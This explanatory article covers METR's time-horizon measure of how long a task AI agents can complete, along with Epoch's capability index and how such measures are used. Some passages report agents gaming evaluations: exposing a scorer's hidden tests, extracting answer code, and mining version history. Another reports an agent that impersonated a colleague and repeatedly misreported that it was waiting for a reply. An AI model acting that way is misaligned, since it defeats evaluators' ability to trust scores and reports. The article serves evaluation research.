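# Measuring how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and how those measures are used in governance

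## What is being measured when an AI works on its own?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions or produce code. An agent is a language model that works in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser to open files, run programs and look things up before it hands in a result. People now give agents jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days, and several research groups try to measure how demanding a job an agent can finish without help. The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and it expresses ability as a length of human working time. The results also matter outside research because many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to what their models can do,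 as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the measure.

### One agent, one task

In METR's munge_data task, the agent has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. The task's human time, which is how long a skilled person needs to complete it, is 56 minutes. Like most of METR's tasks, it consists of instructions (anything from a sentence to a few paragraphs), starter resources (here, the example files), and a scorer, which is code that grades the result between 0 and 1.

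A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, runs the loop of actions and manages its memory. In the basic scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used for most models, the model writes a single command, such as one that lists the files in the working folder. The scaffold executes the command and returns the output, including any error messages, and the model writes its next command. In a run of munge_data, the model might then open two of the examples, write a first version of the program, test it and fix the line that crashed. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a preset usage limit. The scorer then grades the result. If it gives partial marks, METR converts them into success or failure using a threshold meant to represent human performance.

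Each attempt at a task is called a run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome. The transcript is the full record of commands, outputs and reasoning, and the outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

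The same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat runs and use many tasks. METR computes its measure on a fixed suite of tasks, which was expanded from 170 to 228 with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators launch six independent runs of each task, and a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

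Part of that time goes into elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. METR tries out each new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. OpenAI's o1, for example, seemed to struggle with tools in the basic scaffold, so METR gave it another in which the model proposes six commands and rates each twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average rating. Without this work, a test can understate what more skilled users could get the model to do, which matters if the test is meant to find out whether the model is dangerous. A score therefore always measures a model and its scaffold together. The evaluation software can also affect the score. METR compared five models on the same tasks using its old and new software, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher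 on the old software.

### When the scorer is wrong

An automatic scorer can only check what its author thought of checking, so an AI can sometimes pass without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program earns a numerical reward for good results and sometimes finds a trick that earns the reward without them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several cases from tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) made of real bugs in public software projects, some agents searched the project's version history and found information about later versions of the code. When the company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks, models' scores fell by about 15%.

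Agents that can write and run code have many opportunities to cheat on tests. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the scorer's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability was more than 20 times as high when these runs counted as successes as when they counted as failures, and METR considered none of its figures for the model robust. METR usually searches runs for suspicious behaviour with keywords and other language models, then has several people review what this finds.

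NIST argues that when a model's solution violates the evaluator's intent, the test no longer measures what the evaluator thinks it does, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. Comparisons also become unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that does not.

Scorers can also fail good work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a better solution for the customer through a loophole in the airline's policy, but failed because the scorer did not allow for it. Some tasks in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, required a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests looked for it in one particular place. Faults like these are common even in careful suites. In its January 2026 revision, METR dropped 15 of its 170 tasks and changed 53 others, in most cases because the description was confusing,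 the task was easy to reward-hack or the scorer contained errors.

### Why a percentage is not enough

The obvious way to report results is the share of tasks passed, which works well enough for a single test in a single month. It becomes less useful as a test saturates, meaning that its tasks become too easy to separate the best models. According to Anthropic, language models' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year. Once all the strong models score near the top, a slightly better model and an enormously better one will get almost the same score. METR (2026) described its own suite as nearly saturated soon after the January 2026 expansion. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The new version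 of METR's suite contains tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one creates a different problem, because scores on different tests do not share a scale. If last year's model got 80% on an old test and this year's gets 40% on a new one, the two scores cannot show how much has changed. Some test developers also remove questions that current models answer correctly. Kwa and colleagues give Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, as an example. This selection partly explains low model scores on such a test, and it biases comparisons with human performance.

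Answering many short questions is not the same as completing one long task. METR gives the example of 1,000 mathematics problems that each take an hour. Solving them all is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. A thousand people could each solve one in an hour, and a mistake in one would not affect the others. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

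When the steps of a task depend on one another, even a small error rate per step can make failure likely. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task needs 100 correct steps. If errors are independent and permanent, the chance of success is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Real agents can do better because they can notice and repair mistakes, a skill that long tasks test much more than short questions do. When Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause, they found that 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from 2023 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 failures by the later o1.

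Many systems still recover poorly from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the median run, the fault that led to the failure occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. But the pattern fits *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, which found that systems are much better at single steps than at reliably completing long tasks.

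### Difficulty, running time, reliability and supervision

METR's measure, the time horizon, is the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. It uses human time to measure how difficult the tasks are. Many people misread a five-hour horizon as meaning that the agent can work alone for five hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

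Running time is a poor guide to ability because failure takes time too. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. In a simulated software company, one agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, accomplishing nothing in a 22-minute run. The amount of text a model can take in at once is also different from the length of task it can complete. Chen and colleagues point out that a scaffold can help a model with a short text window complete a long task by summarising as it goes.

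Reliability is how often the agent succeeds. A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. METR reports a pattern between these two. On tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. How reliable an agent needs to be depends on the job. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds in 75% of them has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, which is fine for a programmer who can test each answer and keep a good one. Anthropic calculates that the same agent has only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times, which is a problem for a customer-service desk that needs consistent success.

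Supervision is the human work of giving instructions, answering questions, and checking and correcting output. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) warned that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where errors are serious and hard to spot. The note also explains that a longer time horizon need not reduce supervision proportionately. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take more work. METR's suite can't be used to measure how much more, because none of its tasks includes a back-and-forth with a person. That would require recording how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing the rest themselves.

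### Other yardsticks, and two kinds of validity

Human time is one of several possible scales. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Other tests measure what the work is worth or whether anyone would accept it. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, for example, consists of 1,400 freelance programming jobs for which clients paid a total of more than $1 million. Others measure the profit an agent makes running a business in a long simulation, such as the vending-machine company in Vending-Bench.

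Each of these scales raises the question of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the quality its users care about. A written exam about recipes has poor construct validity as a measure of how well people cook, because it tests whether they remember recipes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) offers diagnostic plots for examining the construct validity of METR's measure.

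External validity is whether results on test tasks hold for work outside the test. A learner driver who can park between cones in an empty yard may fail to park on a busty street. Agent tests are often simplified in a similar way. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that in METR's original suite, code decides the final score, no task involves dealing with another agent, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and the environment typically stays the same unless the agent changes it.

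Such differences can matter a good deal. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers read 15 code changes that an agent had written for real software projects. Some had passed all the human-written tests, but the projects could not have accepted any of the 15 without further work. METR estimated that the changes that passed would still need an average of 26 minutes of human work.

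## How is a time horizon worked out?

METR needs to know how long each task in its suite takes a skilled person and how often the agent completes it. Longer tasks are usually harder for agents too, so a curve of success rate against task length slopes downwards. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues set out the method in March 2025, and METR kept it when it enlarged the suite in January 2026.

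### Tasks from one second to thirty hours

The original suite had 170 tasks. Kwa and colleagues took 97 of them from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. METR wrote the remaining 66 for the study and called them SWAA (software atomic actions) because each is a single step that takes a person between one and 30 seconds.

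| Human time | Source | What the person or agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | SWAA | Pick the shell script (a file of commands) from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md |
| 1 minute | HCAST | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | HCAST | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | HCAST | Infer from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write a program that does it (munge_data) |
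| 8 hours | HCAST | Rewrite a program that tests stock trades so that it uses a graphics processor and runs 30 times as fast |
| 8 hours | RE-Bench | Make a script that trains a language model run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour |

Kwa and colleagues judge that a ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as setting up a common package. Tasks need to take about an hour before they could be paid projects on their own.

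The suite includes very short tasks so that it can be used to measure old models. GPT-3 completed none of the HCAST tasks, so without SWAA the suite could not have distinguished it from its predecessor, GPT-2. On SWAA, GPT-3 got 65% right and GPT-2 got 40%. The researchers wrote the SWAA questions before running any model on them, to avoid favouring questions that are easy or hard for models. They then dropped five of their 71 drafts because more than one person had failed them. Horizons are harder to measure when they fall in the gap between the SWAA tasks, most of which take a few seconds, and the HCAST tasks, most of which take more than four minutes.

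### Timing people

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the longer tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST, they worked in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than the others who tried it.

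This setup was too slow for SWAA because it added seconds or even tens of seconds to each attempt. METR's staff answered the SWAA questions instead, in a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. A few very slow people can raise an ordinary average a lot, but they affect the geometric mean less. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted the models' success better.

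Failed attempts don't count towards the human time. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or an interruption, and the bonuses gave them a reason to guess or give up early on a hard task and move on to one that would pay. But the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to drop out, so leaving out failures makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are and the models' horizons come out too low. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

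RE-Bench tasks, by contrast, have no set endpoint, since a script can always run a little faster, so METR gave people eight hours to get the highest score they could. Each task therefore has a fixed human time of eight hours. An agent succeeds if it at least matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task. This may be a demanding standard, because these people could use AI tools.

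Kwa and colleagues had no usable human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they estimated those times from similar tasks and from trial runs that staff had done under looser conditions.

All these times come from people who were new to the problem. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project could be much quicker. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One bug took a maintainer five minutes to fix and a contractor 81. The models' success rates on these problems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

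### Running the agents

The agents get the same tools as the people. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task; the number is now six. Each run has a limit on how much text the model may process and produce. In the original study this limit rarely mattered, since most models stopped improving well before they reached it. More than 80% of that study's successful runs cost less than a tenth of what METR would have paid an engineer to do the same work at a Google salary of about $144 an hour.

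On HCAST tasks that give partial marks, an AI system succeeds if it meets the target score that the human participants were also aiming for. When Kwa and colleagues used the partial marks directly instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours, about twice its usual value. They considered this an overestimate, because averaging half marks on a task is easier than matching a person half the time.

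Reviewers settle suspected cases of reward hacking before the horizon is calculated. METR also checks whether the model had a large enough text allowance to finish. Some runs need repeating because the software failed or the task was faulty.

As a last preparation, METR weights the tasks. HCAST and SWAA contain families of similar tasks, such as making crosswords three and five squares wide. A model that can do one of these can probably do the other, so counting each in full would give too much influence to the kinds of problem with the most variants. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of nine has a total weight of three, compared with one for a task that has no variants.

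### Fitting the curve

METR next fits a curve to each agent's results by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Let t be a task's human time in minutes and p the probability that the agent succeeds. The curve is

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

The fraction p/(1−p) is the odds of success, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. The formula uses the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, which is zero at even odds, positive when success is more likely than failure and negative when it is less likely. Each time the human time doubles, log₂(t) goes up by one and the log-odds fall by β. The larger β is, the more sharply the chance of success drops as tasks get longer. For each agent, the regression finds the values of α and β that best fit that agent's successes and failures.

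The 50% horizon follows directly. At a 50% chance the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so α = β·log₂(t). Dividing by β gives log₂(t) = α/β, and so

50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

At an 80% chance the odds are 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. The same steps give

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.386)/β)

The 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon divided by 2^(1.386/β), so the ratio between the two depends only on β. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with the 50% horizon in place of α.

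For example, an agent might have β = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 120 minutes. Halving 120 minutes twice gives 30 minutes, so the log-odds of success on a 30-minute task are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. That corresponds to odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance of success. Doubling 120 minutes twice gives eight hours, so the log-odds on an eight-hour task are −1.2 and the chance of success is 23%.

| Human time of the task | Predicted chance of success |
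|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

For the 80% horizon, 1.386/0.6 is about 2.31, and 2 to the power of 2.31 is just under 5. Dividing 120 minutes by this gives about 24 minutes. So the agent that has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task has an 80% chance only on tasks about a fifth as long.

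Real models look much like this one. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR's first estimate was a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those figures imply a β of about 0.56. Across the models in the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

By the same formula, the agent in the example would have a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them properly would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. A handful of faulty tasks could also ruin the result, since an agent that succeeds 99% of the time fails so rarely that a few wrongly scored runs would outnumber its real failures.

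METR borrowed the curve from item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and admissions tests, which uses test takers' answers to estimate both their ability and the difficulty of the questions. METR instead uses the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty and estimates only the agent's ability. Kwa and colleagues point out that one model's horizon therefore does not depend on how other models performed, and that it is in minutes or hours rather than the abstract score item-response theory would give. But the method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. This is only roughly true, since Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes.

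### What the 50% refers to

GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved that last third half the time, its overall success rate on these tasks would be a third plus a sixth, or 50%.

The split matters to anyone who plans to retry failed tasks. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt at every two-hour task, it would succeed at least once in six attempts on 98% of them. With GPT-5's pattern, it would do so on about two thirds of the tasks and little more, because retrying does not help much with tasks it fails every time.

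Some tasks are evidently hard for models for reasons other than length. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks; the average correlation between two models' results was about 0.73. A model's success rate also depends on which tasks are in the suite. METR expects that if horizons were measured across all economically valuable work, some would be hundreds or thousands of times as long as others.

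### The seven-month doubling

Kwa and colleagues calculated the horizons of 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and plotted them against release date to see how fast horizons were growing. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o1 reached about 39 minutes and its successor o3 about 110 minutes. The horizon doubled nearly 12 times in the roughly six years between GPT-2 and o3.

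GPT-2 couldn't take in enough text at once to work with METR's scaffold, so METR gave it a score of zero on all HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. This was a safe assumption because the much stronger GPT-3 had also scored zero on them.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon, because steady doubling then appears as a straight line. The best-fitting line had a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. They also tried a straight line through the horizons themselves and a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a certain date, but both fitted the data poorly.

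They had more confidence in the doubling time than in any single model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the trend line across models keeps about the same slope. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, too, every change to the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10%, while the horizons moved a good deal more.

The slope also matters more than the starting horizon for long-range forecasts. Kwa and colleagues estimated when a model might reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) on software tasks, starting from o1's 39 minutes. Their central estimate was mid-2029, assuming that the trend since 2019 continued. That date would be about seven months later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but almost five years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

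The slope depends on how the human times are obtained. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and got a doubling time of around 70 days. The human times for that benchmark are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer who knew the code a little would need. METR timed people on four of the tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, and the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If annotators underestimate how long easy tasks take, weak models get horizons that are too low, and progress from weak models to strong ones looks faster than it was.

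Growth already seemed to be speeding up in 2025. o3 lay well above the long-run trend line, and the trend for models from 2024 and early 2025 was steeper than the long-run one. But that period included only seven leading models, so Kwa and colleagues could not tell whether the change was real or noise.

### A larger suite in January 2026

As METR added models to the plot during 2025, the tasks started to become too easy for them. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 HCAST tasks that had not been ready for the first study. Of the 228 tasks in the new suite, 31 take people at least eight hours. METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

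METR measured 14 models again. The table gives five of the results.

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR attributes most of these differences to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and a small part to its new evaluation software. Most of the new values were within the old margins of error.

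Because the older models' time horizons fell and the newer models' rose, the trend line became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the original suite to 131 days on the new one. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used those models' old horizons for that calculation. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and that the two suites therefore measure slightly different things.

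The estimated growth rate therefore depends heavily on the period chosen. With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year. At 131 days it grows about sevenfold, and at 89 days about 17-fold.

Choices in the analysis also affect the estimated horizon. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, as METR explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The January figures in the table predate this correction.

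### Above sixteen hours

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks around that length, including some that the model fails. Within weeks of the January update, METR was running out of such tasks for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours (margin of error 5.3 to 66 hours), more than twice its predecessor's. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, though in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. The suite had few very long tasks, and the human times for those were more often guesses.

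On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. Above that level, the suite can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60. Trend lines have to account for this limit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, leaves out every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours when it projects METR's trend forward, and attributes this rule to METR.

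The results page is also an incomplete ranking of the best models, because METR has limited staff and gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. The page's update log, which runs to May, shows no published horizon for some recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3.

METR responded to the shortage of long tasks in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published new results for public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The updated plot included longer and more open-ended tasks, with difficulty still measured by how long they take people. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities were still improving exponentially on the new plot, while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

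The same article gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, but the figure in the original paper is seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR calculated in January 2026 for models released since 2023, so the four-month and seven-month figures differ mainly because they cover different years and tasks.

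## What other measures of autonomous work exist?

METR's suite has few tasks that take people longer than a working day, and most of its tasks involve software. Other groups have tried to avoid these limits by measuring something other than human time. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI and others ask experts whether a model's work is good enough to use. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, has them run a simulated business and counts the money they end up with.

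### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Different models often take different tests, which makes their results hard to compare. A plain average would favour models that took easy tests. Item-response theory, the branch of statistics from which METR borrowed its curve, avoids this by estimating the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Epoch uses a version with this equation:

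expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The log-odds of the expected score are a(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the test's slope. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and each extra point of capability raises the log-odds by a.

METR's formula has the same form but uses the logarithms of the model's horizon and the task's human time in place of C and D. Epoch has no human times, so it infers difficulty from the models' scores.

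Suppose that two models take three tests between them and have only test Y in common.

| | Test X | Test Y | Test Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 27% | not taken | 57.5% |
| Model B | not taken | 73% | 27% | 50% |

Model A has the higher average, but model B did far better on test Y. For simplicity, all three tests here have a slope of 0.1. B's 73% on test Y corresponds to log-odds of 1 and A's 27% to log-odds of −1. Dividing the gap of 2 by the slope makes B 20 points more capable than A. A's 88% on test X corresponds to log-odds of 2, so A is 20 points above that test's difficulty. B scored 27% on test Z, so it would need to be 10 points more capable to have an even chance there.

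If A's capability is 130, then B's is 150, and the tests have difficulties of 110, 140 and 160. We can also use these numbers to predict the missing results, which are about 98% for B on test X and about 5% for A on test Z.

The starting value of 130 was arbitrary. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, and neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. An index therefore needs two fixed points, as a temperature scale does. It also needs far more data than this example, because four scores are too few to estimate the slopes too.

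### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI treats each benchmark as a single test and estimates their relative difficulty from models scored on more than one. An old benchmark and a new one can be compared even if no model has been scored on both, as long as a chain of other benchmarks with shared models connects them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which can track progress for longer than any single benchmark stays useful. Epoch sets the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

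The slopes matter because benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate models. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The table shows the scores the formula predicts.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
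|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models much better at capability levels between 140 and 150 than between 160 and 170. In the higher range it is nearly useless, because a ten-point difference in capability changes the score by only about four percentage points, compared with twelve on WeirdML. Educational testers call this slope, the change in score for a given change in capability, a test's discrimination. A discussion of the forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that testers also draw an information curve for each question, which shows the ability levels at which the question measures precisely.

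Epoch uses Bayesian statistics to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, which gives a range of plausible values for each. The published ECI is the mean of the range for capability. The calculation allows for more noise in scores near 50% than in scores near the extremes. For example, if a benchmark's results typically stray by 10 percentage points from an expected score of 50%, they stray by 6 from an expected 90%.

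A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling. This rule excludes models for which nearly every test is too easy or too hard, so although the scale has no maximum, the index depends on a supply of hard benchmarks.

Nothing about a model's release date, developer or computing power enters the calculation. Any trend over time therefore comes from the benchmark scores alone.

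### Scores and trend in 2026

GPT-4 had an ECI of about 126 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

A gain of 14 points has a larger effect on some benchmarks than on others. It would raise a model's score from 50% to about 95% on ARC-AGI, but only to about 75% on WeirdML.

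In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with the leader. Claude Fable 5 had led in June with about 162, so the record rose by almost 12 points in five months, compared with about six on the usual trend.

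Small differences between models' scores mean little. In June, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, while the 90% interval for each model was about six points wide. Scores also change after publication, because Epoch recalculates the index when new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra had 169 points in November, up from the 166 Lee reported earlier in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

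ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well on the direction of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures (ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause.

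### What an index gains and loses without a human unit

Because Epoch does not have to time anyone, its index can include academic questions, visual puzzles and programming tasks. It can also use results that others have already published. Nguyen and Fithian write that this breadth makes the resulting number harder to interpret. A capability score of 174 has no meaning outside the scale, whereas a manager can picture a task that takes an engineer two hours.

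Epoch AI partly makes up for this with charts that convert an ECI value back into the expected score on each benchmark. The charts help readers who know the benchmarks, but readers can't use them to determine what the model could do in an office, because the benchmarks may be poor guides to that.

Equal steps on the scale also need not be equal gains in usefulness. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding would matter enormously, and further improvement much less. On other tasks, an agent may be worthless until it is almost perfectly reliable. If the essay is right, a straight line on the ECI chart doesn't show that AI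 is becoming more useful at a steady rate. The same objection applies to time horizons, although their unit has a meaning of its own.

A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. In Lee's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, Astra led on the overall index by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 on a version that used only mathematics benchmarks. But Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software-engineering version, so the overall ranking would have misled someone choosing a model to write code.

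A single scale works even less well for comparing AI systems with people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds several levels of human performance to Epoch's data and notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single difficulty score can be correct for both. The post therefore uses a multidimensional form of item-response theory to give each test taker four ability scores instead of one. A model can then be far ahead of most people on one axis and behind them on another. Four scores are harder to summarize than one and require more data for each model.

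### Converting one scale into the other

Since many models have both an ECI and a time horizon, people have tried to translate between the two. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of 126 and a 50% horizon of 3.6 minutes on METR's January 2026 suite, and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes. The horizon doubled almost six times over those 24 points, or about once every four points. At that rate, if ECI rose 14 points a year, the horizon would double every three and a half months, which is close to the figures METR calculated for recent models.

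The conversion is much less reliable for a single model. Claude Opus 4.5 has nearly the same ECI as GPT-5, but its horizon in the same METR update was 320 minutes, about 50% longer than GPT-5's. Extending the rule to Claude Fable 5.2 would give a 50% horizon of more than 200 hours, but METR trusted its suite only up to 16 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80% horizons inferred from ECI were more than 30 times as long as those OpenAI and Google had measured on their own work.

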